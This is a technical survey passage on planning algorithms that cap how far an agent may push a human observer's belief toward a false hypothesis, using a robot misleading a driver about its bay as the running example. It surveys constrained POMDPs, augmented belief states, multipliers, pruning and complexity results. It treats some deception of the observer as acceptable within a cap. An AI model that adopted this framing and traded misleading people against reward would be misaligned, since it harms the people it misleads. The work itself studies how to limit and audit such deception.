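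Their argument about accountability matters most for a limit on deception. An auditor can check the claim "The driver's modelled belief in B never passes 0.65", and a regulator can dispute it. If the operator raises the cap to 0.7, everyone can see the change. Lowering the penalty weight from 16 to 15 has the same effect on the robot but looks like routine tuning.

Finally, a hard limit does not require designers to decide how much reward would justify a given amount of false belief, a decision few of them could defend. The limit still reduces the robot's reward, but the designer can see by how much. Any cap from 0.6 up to just under 0.692 reduces it by the same 2 units, so choosing a stricter cap within that range loses no more reward.

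*Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) gives some evidence from planning under uncertainty too. In one test, a robot had to find its position without going over a cliff. The constrained planner, which adjusts a multiplier as it searches, got more reward than any mixture of the paper's penalized solutions would have at the same constraint cost. This can't be a general advantage, because when the limit is on an average, a mixture of optimal penalized solutions can match the exact constrained optimum. The difference must come from the approximate search or from the particular penalty weights tested.

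### When no plan meets the limit

A hard limit gives no guidance if every plan breaks it, as happens when the driver's belief in B starts at 0.7. That belief then peaks at 0.7 for left-left, 0.778 for right-left and 0.84 for right-right. An algorithm that adjusts a multiplier would raise it forever. Ramirez and colleagues note that this is a useful sign that a constraint is impossible to satisfy.

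A slack variable $s$ lets the planner exceed the cap, with a penalty proportional to the excess. The planner maximizes $R - ps$ subject to $M \le c + s$ and $s \ge 0$. For the driver who starts at 0.5, right-right exceeds the cap by 0.042, and the planner chooses right-left once $p$ is above 47.3. For the driver who starts at 0.7, the planner with $p = 50$ chooses left-left, which at least does not make the error worse. The weakness is that small breaches incur only small penalties. With $p = 50$, a plan with a peak of 0.66 and a reward of 8.6 would beat right-left.

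A ranked objective prevents the planner from trading the limit against reward. The planner first finds the plans that do best on the limit and then chooses the most rewarding of them. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) derive such a ranking from an axiom they call Safety First, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, is worse than no chance. No single reward can express this preference, because however large the penalty, a small enough chance of incurring it would be worth taking. The preference still satisfies the independence axiom, so under a standard discounting condition a deterministic optimal policy always exists, as in an ordinary MDP.

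The result depends on what the designer ranks first:

- The lowest peak belief leads to left-left, which gives up a unit of reward to improve on a peak of 0.6 that the cap already allowed.
- The smallest excess over the cap leads to right-left for the driver who starts at 0.5 and to left-left for the one who starts at 0.7.
- The lowest probability of a breach also leads to right-left for the first driver. For the second driver, every plan is certain to breach the cap, so all three tie and the robot takes right-right, raising the belief to 0.84.

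The excess is therefore the best of these to rank first. Even so, a strict ranking can be wasteful in a random world, because the agent would give up any amount of reward to reduce the expected excess very slightly. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that ranked objectives suit only goals that one should never trade off. They also cite a 2015 algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib that lets the first objective fall short of its best value by a set amount.

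Slack of this kind is measured from the best the agent can achieve. This makes it risky for a limit on belief, because an observer who is already more mistaken can get less protection. Suppose the designer ranks peak belief first and allows a slack of 0.15. For the driver who starts at 0.5, the best peak is 0.5, so the robot may go up to 0.65 and chooses right-left. For the driver who starts at 0.7, the robot may go up to 0.85, and it turns right twice.

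## Exact methods: which survive and which fail

The robot in the two-bay example has three ways to reach bay A, so a designer can check each one against the cap by hand. But a route with 20 two-way junctions has $2^{20}$ sequences of turns, or about a million. Planners normally avoid checking every sequence by solving the last decision first and reusing the answer for every history that leads to it. This also works under a posterior cap if the state includes the observer's belief. Several other standard methods fail, mostly because they assume that value varies linearly or smoothly with belief.

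### Deleting states above the cap

The augmented state $(s, b)$ pairs the robot's position with the driver's posterior. If the observer updates by Bayes' rule, the probabilities for the next pair depend only on the present pair and the action. Lepers and colleagues use this to turn observer-aware planning into an ordinary MDP over these pairs. A limit in that MDP need not be linear in belief. Surprisal, for example, is a nonlinear function of the posterior, but it has a single value in each augmented state, so the planner can compare that value with a limit or add it to a cost.

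For a per-history limit, the planner can then proceed in three steps:

1. Generate every augmented state that the agent can reach, and delete those in which $b(F) > c$.
2. Work backward from the end. Delete an action if any of its possible results is gone, and delete a state if it has no actions left. Repeat until nothing changes.
3. Solve what remains as an ordinary MDP.

In the two-bay example, the first step deletes the state that follows two right turns, where the driver's belief is 0.692. The second step deletes the action that leads there, and the third finds right-left, with a reward of 8.

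The backward step matters more when there are dead ends. Suppose the roadworks also close the left exit at the second junction to a robot that has just turned right. A belief of 0.6 is within the cap, but the only remaining exit raises it to 0.692, which is over the cap. The planner therefore deletes the state at 0.6 as well, and the robot takes left-left for a reward of 7. A planner that checked only the next belief would send the robot right at the first junction and leave it stuck at the second.

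*Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) studies a closely related problem, in which an agent's running total of costs must never exceed a budget. With two hypotheses, the log-odds form of the posterior cap is such a budget, and left turns have negative costs, which the paper's model allows and uses for refuelling stops. McMahan and Zhu add the running total to the state and prove that solving the resulting MDP gives the best policy for the constrained problem.

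The planner builds its states forward, taking only actions that cannot exceed the budget at the next step. The result may include dead ends unless every state has an action that uses none of the budget. Waiting could be such an action for the robot, if the driver thinks a robot bound for A is as likely to wait as one bound for B.

### Linear programs for average and chance limits

Deletion does not work for an average limit, because a history above the cap is acceptable if others make up for it. A linear program can find the best mixture. Let $x(\tilde s, a)$ be the probability that the robot passes through augmented state $\tilde s$ and takes action $a$ there. The program is

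$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{\tilde s, a} x(\tilde s, a)\, R(\tilde s, a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{\tilde s, a} x(\tilde s, a)\, C(\tilde s, a) \le \hat c$$

together with one equation for each augmented state $\tilde s'$, which makes the probability of leaving it equal to the probability of arriving:

$$\sum_{a} x(\tilde s', a) = \mathbf{1}(\tilde s' = \tilde s_0) + \sum_{\tilde s, a} x(\tilde s, a)\, \tilde T(\tilde s, a, \tilde s')$$

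Here $\tilde s_0$ is the initial augmented state and $\tilde T$ gives the transition probabilities between augmented states. To limit the average peak, the designer must also add the highest belief so far to the state.

For an average peak of 0.65, the solution gives a first right turn a probability of 0.78, and a second right turn the same. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1, so after one right turn the robot always makes another. This mixture earns 9.34. For the 10% chance limit, the designer sets $C = 1$ for entering a state above the cap and $\hat c = 0.1$. The robot now always turns right at the first junction and does so again at the second with probability 0.1, for a reward of 8.2. In both cases it randomizes at only one junction. Programs of this kind with one limit always have an optimal solution that randomizes in at most one state.

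### A linear program over posteriors

A similar method works for Bayesian persuasion, where the sender designs signals instead of moving through a world. Babichenko and colleagues cover the set of possible posteriors with a grid, and a linear program chooses how often each grid point should occur, with the constraint that the posteriors average to the prior. An average limit adds one more constraint to the program, and a per-history limit removes the grid points that violate that limit.

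If the number of states of the world is fixed and the utility function is of a common kind, the computing time is polynomial in the number of limits and in $1/\varepsilon$. The resulting rule gives the sender a utility within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible and exceeds each limit by at most $\varepsilon$. The method covers limits on KL divergence and entropy. It can also satisfy the limits exactly if some rule satisfies all of them by some margin, because the program can then use slightly tighter limits. Without that condition, a grid might miss the only distribution that complies.

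With $k$ states of the world and $m$ limits, the sender needs at most $k$ different posteriors for the best rule under per-history limits and at most $k + m$ under average limits. Babichenko and colleagues prove the first bound and show that the second, due to Doval and Skreta, cannot be improved. In their example with two states and a per-history cap of 0.65, the best rule used only the posteriors 0 and 0.65. The bound of $k$ also applies to a cap on false beliefs. Such a cap leaves gaps in the set of permitted posteriors, but the proof requires only that the set be closed.

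However, one common simplification fails under a limit on posteriors. In ordinary persuasion, a sender can merge all signals that lead to the same action into one recommendation, such as "wait", so the program needs only one signal per action. But recommended actions alone do not contain enough information to check the limit, and merging signals can break it. For example, if the receiver waits whenever state 1 has a probability of at least 0.5, a single recommendation to wait would merge the posteriors of 1 and 0.5 from the earlier example into 0.75, which breaks the cap on false beliefs.

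The method also becomes impractical with many states. A grid with a spacing of 0.01 has 101 points for two states and about 4 trillion for ten. Babichenko and colleagues cite a result by Dughmi and Xu which implies that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the best utility within a constant factor in time polynomial in the number of states.

A robot planner cannot use this program unchanged, because the misinformed driver's posteriors do not average to the prior and the roads may not allow every posterior on the grid. The previous program's equations for arriving and leaving replace that averaging condition.

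### How many posteriors there are

The amount of computation needed to plan with augmented states depends mainly on how many different posteriors can occur. In the running example, every turn moves the log-odds by the same amount, so the posterior at each junction depends on the number of right turns so far, not their order. After 20 junctions, the roughly one million possible sequences of turns lead to 21 posteriors. When all the earlier junctions are included, the planner has 231 combinations of junction and posterior to consider.

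McMahan and Zhu define the cost diversity, $D$, as the largest number of different running totals at any step. Their method's planning time grows in proportion to $H S^2 A n D$, where $H$ is the number of steps, $S$ the number of physical states, $A$ the number of actions and $n$ the number of different costs that one action can have.

The number of posteriors is small only because the steps are equal. Wrong turns waste more distance at some junctions than at others, and the driver should treat the more wasteful ones as stronger evidence. If every junction had its own step size, almost every sequence of turns could end at a different posterior. Finding the best policy would then resemble the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. McMahan and Zhu use this resemblance to prove that planning under a running budget is NP-complete, even with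 one physical state and two actions. With two or more budgets, it is NP-hard to find any policy that satisfies them all, whatever its reward.

Their planner avoids this problem by rounding each cost down to a multiple of a small unit $\ell$, so over $H$ steps the recorded total falls short of the real one by at most $H\ell$. Reducing the budget by $H\ell$ keeps the real total within the original budget. For 20 junctions and a total error of 0.05 in log-odds, $\ell$ is 0.0025. The planner then needs at most about 3,250 values, and the reduced budget lowers the cap from 0.65 to 0.639.

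In the two-bay example, this reduction doesn't lower the robot's reward. But the best reward can jump as the budget changes. If the cap had been 0.605, the same reduction would have lowered it to 0.593, ruling out right-left and reducing the robot's reward by another unit.

Rounding can save a lot of time. On random knapsack problems, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while a rounded version that could exceed the budget by 10% took 2 seconds for 100 steps.

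### The worst case

When there are many types, the observer's posterior can store a lot of information about the agent's past choices. Miura and Zilberstein use this to prove that observer-aware planning over a finite horizon is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory polynomial in the size of the input, with no limit on time. In their proof, each type stands for one variable in a logical formula, and the observer permanently rules out a type when the agent sets its variable to false. With $n$ variables, the posterior can record $2^n$ different combinations of choices, and the final reward depends on whether the recorded combination makes the formula true.

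The problem remains NP-hard even when the world is deterministic and the agent may use only stationary policies, in which the action depends on the physical state alone.

These results do not settle how hard it is to plan under a posterior cap. Miura and Zilberstein's proofs use rewards that depend on the belief in complicated ways, but checking a cap only requires comparing one sum with a number. McMahan and Zhu's proof allows the costs to take any values, but an observer's log-odds steps depend on one another because each type's action probabilities must add up to one. For two types and equal steps, planning is easy, as the count of 231 shows.

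Miura and Zilberstein also tested an exact method, AO*, which builds a tree of decisions and chance outcomes by extending the most promising partial plan. Given an hour and 2 GB of memory, it solved the block-stacking problems, where it could discard much of the tree. It ran out of time or memory on some maze and car problems, where sampling-based tree search still found good policies.

### Why methods for POMDPs do not transfer

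A designer might hope to reuse the many fast solvers for POMDPs, since these also plan over beliefs. As Fehr, Buffet and colleagues explain in *ρ-POMDPs have Lipschitz-Continuous ε-Optimal Value Functions*, many of the best solvers exploit the shape of the optimal value, which is piecewise linear and convex in the agent's belief. It can be written

$$V(b) = \max_i \; \alpha_i \cdot b$$

Each alpha-vector $\alpha_i$ lists one plan's value in each hidden state, and its dot product with the belief $b$ is the plan's expected value. These vectors make a solver fast because an improvement found at one belief also applies to nearby beliefs.

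Alpha-vectors require the expected reward to be linear in belief. This holds when the belief only averages over states the agent cannot distinguish, but not when the reward depends on an observer's belief, for example through its Euclidean distance from the truth, which Miura and Zilberstein use.

A cap also breaks convexity. Suppose the robot is at the second junction after a right turn, and let the driver's present belief in B vary. If that belief is at most 0.553, the robot can turn right again without pushing it above the cap of 0.65, and the robot's best reward is 10. If the belief is between 0.553 and 0.65, the robot must turn left, for a reward of 8. Above 0.65, the belief already exceeds the cap. A convex function never rises above the straight line between two of its points, but here the best reward at 0.55 is 10, while the average of the best rewards at 0.5 and 0.6 is 9.

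The value function of an ordinary POMDP is convex because extra information cannot hurt an agent on average, since the agent can always ignore it. The driver's belief, however, is a feature of the world that the robot's actions change, not information that the robot can ignore.

Miura and Zilberstein considered recasting their model as a POMDP, with the agent's possible goals as hidden states and its moves as observations, but the resulting numbers are not valid observation probabilities. A translation exists in principle, because both problems are PSPACE-complete. However, it would go through a logical formula, and they expect no practical benefit from it.

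Interpolation between beliefs fails for a related reason. Another right turn would move a driver at 0.55 to 0.647, which is within the cap, but it would move a driver at 0.56 to 0.656, which exceeds it. A planner that solved the problem at 0.55 and applied the answer to nearby beliefs would therefore break the cap. Lepers and colleagues note that values in observer-aware planning can jump in this way even without a cap, so they do not generalize from one belief to another. When the reward depends on the agent's own belief instead, near-optimal values are Lipschitz-continuous, so a small change in belief can cause only a proportionally small change in value.

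A grid can still be useful if the planner handles the errors carefully. *Approximation Algorithms for Observer Aware MDPs* (Miura, Buffet and Zilberstein, 2024) divides the observer's belief into a regular grid and proves guarantees for the resulting algorithms. When there are two hypotheses and a hard cap on belief in the false one, the planner can guard against exceeding the cap by always rounding that belief up.

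### Policies that ignore the history

Solving the MDP over physical states alone takes much less computation, but the resulting policy cannot adapt to what the observer already believes. In a small example from Gan and Mandal, a process starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and both lead to state 3, where the agent can take an action with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The expected future cost must be zero from state 1 but may be as high as 1 from state 2. A stationary policy has to treat every arrival at state 3 alike, so it can never take the action and earns nothing. A policy that depends on the starting state can take the action whenever the process started in state 2, which is half the time.

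The same thing happens to a robot that may reach a junction with the driver's belief at 0.4 or at 0.6. A right turn is safe at 0.4 but not at 0.6. Adding the posterior to the state supplies the missing memory.

Gan and Mandal study subprocess-constrained MDPs, where each state has its own threshold for the cost still to come. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard, but that a near-optimal policy with memory can be found in polynomial time. A stationary policy must make the same choice at a state however the agent got there, so decisions in otherwise separate histories constrain each other, whereas an agent with memory can decide separately for each history.

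Their algorithm, value-set iteration, keeps a set of pairs for each state, each giving an expected reward and an expected cost that a compliant policy might achieve from there. Each set starts as a square large enough to contain every possible pair. In each round, the algorithm keeps only the pairs that the agent could produce by randomizing over its actions now and achieving some pair from the next state's set afterward. It also removes pairs whose cost exceeds the state's threshold.

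The sets shrink toward exactly the pairs that compliant policies can achieve. Starting from sets that are too large is important because this procedure has other fixed points, including one in which every set is empty. Ordinary value iteration, by contrast, converges from any starting point.

To finish in finite time, the algorithm rounds the sets outward to a grid. The resulting policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best compliant reward and exceeds each threshold by at most $\delta$. For a fixed discount factor, the running time is polynomial in the problem size, $1/\varepsilon$ and $1/\delta$, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of different costs. An example with four states and five actions took 37 rounds. Writing out the whole policy could take exponential space, so the agent stores only a target pair. At each step, a linear program splits the target into probabilities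 for the current actions and a new target for each possible next state.

For the driver, the method would have to use augmented states, so its running time would be polynomial in their number. Its limit would also differ from Ho and colleagues' recursive limit. Suppose crossing the cap costs 1 and the threshold is 0.1 everywhere, with no discounting. The robot may then turn right a second time with probability 0.1, as under the chance limit. The recursive limit with a budget of 0.1 forbids this because it also includes the cost the robot has already incurred.

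### An observer who sees only part of the route

All the methods above assume that the driver sees every turn. Lepers and colleagues drop this assumption but still assume that the agent knows everything the observer has seen. That is realistic if, for example, the agent knows which parts of a corridor a camera covers. The observer now has to estimate the agent's position as well as its goal, so the augmented state contains the observer's belief over both.

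An observer's beliefs can also change when it sees nothing. In one small maze, the agent avoids a visible cell that it would probably have crossed on its way to the middle goal. The observer's belief in that goal falls, even though it has not seen the agent anywhere. A planner with a posterior cap must therefore check the belief at every step, including steps when the observer sees nothing.

The planner uses a version of heuristic search value iteration (HSVI) that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each augmented state. It simulates runs in which the agent takes the action with the highest upper bound. It follows the outcome of that action that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, then updates the bounds on the way back. The search ends when the two bounds at the start are close enough. POMDP solvers usually store such bounds as alpha-vectors or similar structures.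 This version has to store separate numbers for every augmented state it visits, so an update at one state doesn't improve the bounds at neighboring beliefs.

For the initial upper bound, the planner solves the task without the observer and assumes the best possible reward from beliefs. For the initial lower bound, it takes a fixed policy that ignores the observer and assumes the worst possible reward from beliefs. A designer who added a hard cap would need a different lower bound, because the fixed policy might break the cap, and every policy that obeys it might earn less than the original bound.

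Lepers and colleagues tested the planner in mazes with visible and hidden cells and compared it with a plan that was optimal for an ordinary agent. All rewards are penalties, so values closer to zero are better.

| Task | Observer-aware plan | Ordinary plan |
|---|---|---|
| Show that the goal is the left one | −3.59 | −4.12 |
| Show that the goal is the middle one | −3.10 | −3.56 |
| Show the goal when visible cells reveal the agent half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 |
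| Avoid looking random | −1.05 | −1.51 |
| Make the next action predictable | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Make the next position predictable | −2.46 | −8.40 |

In the first task, the agent returns to the same visible cell several times before heading for the goal. In the third, it takes a longer route with more visible cells, since it may go unnoticed in any one of them. The searches ran until the bounds differed by less than 0.001 or an hour had passed. They converged much faster on the two prediction tasks, probably because that maze has fewer open spaces and so fewer routes to consider. These tests show that the augmented state is workable for an observer with a limited view, but none includes a limit on belief.

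### When the agent cannot tell what the observer saw

Suppose the driver notices each turn with probability 0.5, and misses turns for reasons unrelated to their direction. If the robot turns right twice, the driver notices both turns in 25% of runs, and the belief reaches 0.692 only in those runs. A 10% chance limit therefore allows the robot to choose right-right 40% of the time and right-left otherwise, for an average reward of 8.8.

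The robot can do better if it sees whether the driver is looking. If the driver missed the first right turn, the belief is still 0.5, and a second right turn can raise it only to 0.6. The robot can turn right again in those runs, which are half of the total, and turn left in the others. This earns 9 without ever exceeding the cap.

| Limit | Robot cannot tell what the driver saw | Robot can tell |
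|---|---|---|
| Per-history | 8 | 9 |
| Chance limit of 10% | 8.8 | 9.4 |
| Average peak at most 0.65 | 10 | 10 |

The average limit allows right-right in every run, because the missed turns bring the average peak down to 0.598. A camera that tracks the driver's gaze would add 1 unit of reward per trip under the per-history limit and none under the average limit.

A robot that cannot tell what the driver saw must keep a probability distribution over the driver's possible posteriors. After two right turns, it assigns probability 0.25 to the driver having a belief of 0.5, probability 0.5 to a belief of 0.6, and probability 0.25 to a belief of 0.692. The problem is now a POMDP with a hidden augmented state. Rewards and costs are linear in the robot's distribution over augmented states, so alpha-vectors are valid again, though over a larger set of states.

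The recursive limit of Ho and colleagues now also differs from a per-history limit. The two coincided when the robot always knew whether it had broken the cap. Now it knows only that two right turns break the cap with probability 0.25. A recursive budget of 0.1 rules out turning right twice, and a budget of 0.3 always allows it.

Ho and colleagues' algorithm for such problems, ARCS, first uses alpha-vectors to find a policy with nearly the lowest possible cost. It then builds a tree of situations, each with the agent's belief and remaining budget. It repeatedly samples a sequence of situations, updates bounds on their rewards and costs, and prunes those in which even the lowest possible cost would exceed the budget. For each situation, it also records a number of steps for which the limit is sure to hold. It stops when the policy satisfies the limit forever and its reward is within a chosen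 distance of the optimum, but on some problems it may never stop.

With 300 seconds per problem, ARCS found compliant policies on all six benchmarks. Compliance reduced reward more on some of them than on the problems described earlier. On the largest rock-sampling problem, ARCS earned 6.61, compared with 10.78 for an ordinary constrained solver that overran its budget in 36% of runs. On a problem with several tunnels, it earned 1.03, compared with 1.61 for the ordinary solver, which overran in half its runs. An older point-based method that also tracks the remaining budget never overran on the two larger rock-sampling problems but earned no reward on either.

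Only part of the gap comes from the stricter limit. Ho and colleagues also ran ARCS with a budget so large that it had no effect. On the middle rock-sampling problem, ARCS reached 14.9 after 300 seconds and 15.3 after 1,000, while a leading unconstrained solver reached 23.9 and 24.0. The unconstrained solver can use alpha-vectors throughout, but ARCS has to treat the same belief as a separate situation for each remaining budget.

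### When noise can break the cap whatever the agent does

Suppose instead that the driver sees every turn but mistakes its direction 10% of the time, without knowing it, and that the robot cannot tell when. The driver reaches 0.692 whenever both turns look like right turns. This has probability 0.81 for right-right, 0.09 for right-left and 0.01 for left-left.

The backward procedure shows that no plan now satisfies a per-history cap of 0.65. From a belief of 0.6, either turn may look like a right turn and raise the belief to 0.692, so the planner deletes the state at 0.6. Either turn at the first junction may lead to that state, so the planner deletes the starting state too.

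In this case, McMahan and Zhu's method reports that the problem is infeasible, and so does Gan and Mandal's if the set of pairs at the start is empty. When ARCS finds no permissible action, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost and records that the limit no longer holds for any number of steps. A robot already on the road needs a rule like this because it has to take some action.

A chance limit remains usable if the designer sets it above the lowest achievable probability, which is 1% here. The planner can find that probability by first ignoring reward and minimizing the chance of a breach. At a limit of 5%, the robot's best policy is to split its runs equally between right-left and left-left, which earns a reward of 7.5. At 10%, it can take right-left almost every time and earn 8.03.

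The designer could also limit only the risk that the robot adds to the unavoidable risk. Compared with left-left, right-left raises the probability of a breach by 0.08 and right-right raises it by 0.80, so an allowance of 0.1 would permit right-left but not right-right. Like any slack measured from the best achievable result, this allowance protects some observers less than others. The worse the driver's view of the road, the more often the robot may leave the driver with a belief above the cap.

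## Search and learning for larger problems

Exact planning becomes impractical when almost every sequence of turns leads to a different posterior. For larger problems, a planner can sample some of the possible histories, or a designer can train a policy on examples. Both approaches take less computation, but they may miss a history in which the agent exceeds the cap. Researchers built most of these methods for other purposes, so their experiments concern an agent's beliefs about its surroundings more than an observer's beliefs.

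### Sampling the augmented states

Miura and Zilberstein plan actions and messages together using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures from many short simulations. Each situation in the tree is an augmented state. One simulation goes as follows:

1. Start from the present situation and follow the tree downward. At each situation $s$, choose the action $a$ with the highest value of $Q(s,a) + C\sqrt{\ln N(s)/N(s,a)}$. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average return from that action so far, and $N$ counts visits, so actions that the search has rarely tried get a bonus.
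2. On reaching a situation with an untried action, try it and add the result to the tree.
3. Estimate the value of the new situation with a rollout, which means simulating a simple fixed policy from there.
4. Pass the total reward back up the tree and update the averages and counts.

The agent runs 10,000 such simulations, takes the best action found and starts again from the new situation. The search finds the optimal plan with enough simulations, but no fixed number is guaranteed to be enough.

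Messages make the search tree much wider. With nine moves and five messages (including silence), there are 45 combinations to try in every situation, and many of them include a message that is bad whatever the move. Miura and Zilberstein therefore split each decision, so the search chooses a message first, then a move. Once a message has done badly a few times, the search rarely tries it with the other moves. They also tested the opposite order.

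The split and ordinary searches were compared on 60 random mazes and 30 recycling problems. In the recycling problems, a robot arm sorts waste in front of an observer who doesn't know whether it has learned which bin is for diapers and which is for bottles. The arm often drops an item in the wrong bin by accident, and the observer may take this for ignorance. The arm can announce which bin it is aiming for, but it incurs a penalty for doing so. Splitting helped most clearly in the recycling problems. It made less difference in the mazes, and it did harm on only a few problems.

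This is the only tree search discussed here that its authors tested on an observer's belief, and the belief affected only the reward. A designer could add a posterior cap by deleting each new situation that exceeds the cap. The rollouts would also need to change, because Miura and Zilberstein's follow the best plan for the task and send no messages. After one right turn, such a rollout would turn right again and return a reward of 10, although the cap forbids that plan. The search would therefore overrate the first right turn until it had explored the second junction and found that the cap allowed only the left turn, for a reward of 8.

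### One multiplier for the whole tree

When the limit applies to an average, the search can adjust a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ as it runs. Jamgochian and colleagues do this for constrained POMDPs with continuous states, actions and observations. Their search keeps two averages for every action, the expected reward $Q$ and the expected cost $Q_C$. It chooses actions by $Q - \lambda Q_C$ plus the bonus for rarely tried ones. After each simulation, it checks the expected cost of the action that currently seems best for the first step. The multiplier rises if that cost is over the budget, which makes the next simulations more cautious, and falls if it is under. If several actions nearly tie at the end, a small linear program computes the probabilities for choosing among them.

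In a continuous space, the same observation would almost never occur twice during the search, so the search tree would be wide but only one step deep. Jamgochian and colleagues prevent this by limiting a situation with $N$ visits to about $kN^{a}$ branches, where $k$ and $a$ are chosen constants. With $k = 1$ and $a = 0.5$, a situation has about 10 branches after 100 visits.

In LightDark, one of their test problems, an agent must stop near position 0 but starts out unsure where it is. It can find out by moving to a lit area at 10, but there is a cliff at 12. The average cost from going over the cliff must be at most 0.1. Three versions of the search, which differ in how they store beliefs, all met this limit, with average rewards of 51.9, 17.1 and −6.5. The version that did best on LightDark did worst on a second problem, where the agent chases a moving target. The third problem is to store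 carbon dioxide underground without any leaks, and all three versions had an average cost of 0.001, slightly above the limit of zero.

The search also tends to overestimate costs. In LightDark, a step of 5 toward the light is safe because the agent can look around before moving again. But some simulations follow it with an unsafe move, and including these in the average gave the step an estimated cost of 0.32, over three times the budget. Jamgochian and colleagues therefore added an option to pass only the lowest cost among the next actions up the tree, which reduced the estimate to zero. This option can underestimate costs. For the robot, it would assign a peak belief of 0.6 to a first right turn, which is correct only if the robot turns left afterward.

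According to the paper, the search is guaranteed to satisfy the limit only as the number of simulations grows without bound, so a planner that has to stop after a second has no guarantee. Restricting the number of branches can also make the search miss a part of the tree that moves the observer far toward false beliefs. The paper also describes using a single multiplier everywhere as a weakness, since different situations call for different amounts of caution.

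### A multiplier for every history

*Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (Stocco, Chundi and colleagues, 2024) shows how a search with a single multiplier can miss the best plan. In its example, the best plan within the budget begins with the same action as a plan that exceeds the budget. A low multiplier leads the search to the plan that exceeds the budget, and a high one leads it to a cautious plan with little reward.

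The two-bay example has the same structure. No single weight on the driver's peak belief makes the robot choose right-left, but using a different weight at each step can. The robot turns right at the start if the weight is below 10 and it will turn left next. After that turn, it turns left if the weight is above 21.7.

Stocco and colleagues give every history in the tree its own multiplier, which starts at the value of the preceding history's multiplier. The search also passes the remaining budget down the tree and updates it as in the recursive limit of Ho and colleagues. Each multiplier then rises if the costs below its history exceed the remaining budget and falls if they do not.

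With an average limit, the robot would still not settle on right-left. If it always turns left at the second junction, the peak stays below the limit, so the multiplier at that junction falls until the robot mixes right-left with right-right. More than half of all drivers then end up above the cap.

The table compares one multiplier with local multipliers. In the tiger problem, an agent listens at two doors before opening one.

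| Problem | Budget | Over budget, one multiplier | Over budget, local multipliers | Reward, one multiplier | Reward, local multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 0.9 | 59% of runs | 27% | −4.83 | −16.17 |
| LightDark | 0.1 | 10% | 2% | 30.3 | 28.0 |
| Carbon storage | 0 | 80% | 90% | 3.90 | 3.93 |

On LightDark, local multipliers prevented most of the overruns with little or no loss of reward. The search spent 63% of its simulations on the safe step of 5, up from 49%, and chose that step in 82% of runs, up from 65%. On the tiger problem, the agent listened more before opening a door and earned much less reward. With one multiplier, the average cost on this problem was 0.66, well within the budget of 0.9, but most runs exceeded the budget.

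The carbon storage result comes from only ten runs per method, so the difference between 80% and 90% means little. But an average cost of 0.001 corresponds to a leak in most runs. Stocco and colleagues explain that when the budget is zero, one high multiplier makes the planner cautious enough in every situation, so local multipliers add nothing. Local multipliers can also take longer to converge, because each must do so separately, and they give no guarantee if the search stops early.

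### Pruning instead of charging

A posterior cap that must hold in every history can be written as a constraint with a cost budget of zero. Suppose the cost is 1 whenever the driver's belief exceeds 0.65 and 0 otherwise. The multiplier rises each time the search finds that its highest-scoring plan breaks the cap, and it never falls because the cost is never below the budget. Any multiplier above 2 should make the robot choose right-left.

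In a tree search, however, a very high multiplier can do harm. Suppose it has reached 100, and the search still tries a second right turn in 2% of its visits to the second junction. The estimated value of the first right turn is then

$$0.98 \times 8 + 0.02 \times (10 - 100) = 6.04$$

Left-left earns 7, so the robot turns left at the first junction to avoid a mistake it would never have made at the second.

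Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, found this behavior in a simulated robot vacuum cleaner that had to reach an exit without entering a forbidden area. When a multiplier penalized unsafe actions, the robot went as far from the forbidden area as it could and never reached the exit in 70 runs. With their own method, which deletes unsafe actions from the tree instead of penalizing them, the robot usually ended up near the exit. Neither method led to a collision.

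Their search checks each new belief $b$ when it creates it, using the function $\phi$ and the threshold $\delta$ from their 2023 chance limit. If $\phi(b) < \delta$, the search removes the action that led to $b$, together with everything below it, and corrects the averages above. For example, suppose a situation has 20 visits. In ten of them the search tried an action worth 10, and in the other ten an action worth 8, so the average is 9. If the search now discovers that the first action can lead to a breach, it subtracts that action's total:

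$$\frac{20 \times 9 - 10 \times 10}{20 - 10} = 8$$

The forbidden action no longer influences any decision higher in the tree. Because of these corrections, the tree contains only permitted actions whenever the search stops. The limit must hold with probability 1, so it is a per-history limit. For one version of the algorithm, Zhitnikov and Indelman also prove that the estimated values converge to those of the best permitted plan, with an exponentially shrinking chance of error. The proof assumes bounded rewards and some chance of sampling actions arbitrarily close to the best one.

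Like the earlier planner, the search can miss a breach in a future it has not sampled. To reduce this risk, it also checks the robot's predicted belief after an action, before any observation arrives. This belief is the average of the beliefs that the possible observations would lead to, so if it fails the threshold, at least one of them must fail too, even if the search hasn't sampled it.

The extra check made a large difference in a task where a robot must push a puck into a goal without touching the edges. Each row covers 20 runs, and $\delta$ is the required probability of being safe.

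| $\delta$ | Predicted belief checked? | Runs without a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | yes | 30% | 85% |
| 0.7 | yes | 70% | 80% |
| 0.7 | no | 30% | 90% |
| 1 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | no | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, every belief in the tree was completely safe, but the robot still collided in 80% of runs because the search had not sampled the dangerous futures. With the extra check, the robot never collided, but it also never reached the goal.

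The method did better when the search had very little time. On another version of LightDark, with only 15 simulations per decision, the search with a multiplier had collisions in 16 of 70 runs, while the pruning search had none. But the pruning search earned less, averaging −115 compared with −76.

### From the agent's belief to the observer's

Jamgochian, Stocco, Zhitnikov and their co-authors all tested their searches on the agent's own belief. The driver's belief is easier to work with in some ways. If the robot can see its surroundings and knows what the driver has seen, it can calculate the driver's posterior exactly instead of approximating it from samples. In a predictable world, each action has only one result, so a single check shows whether it breaks the cap at the next step.

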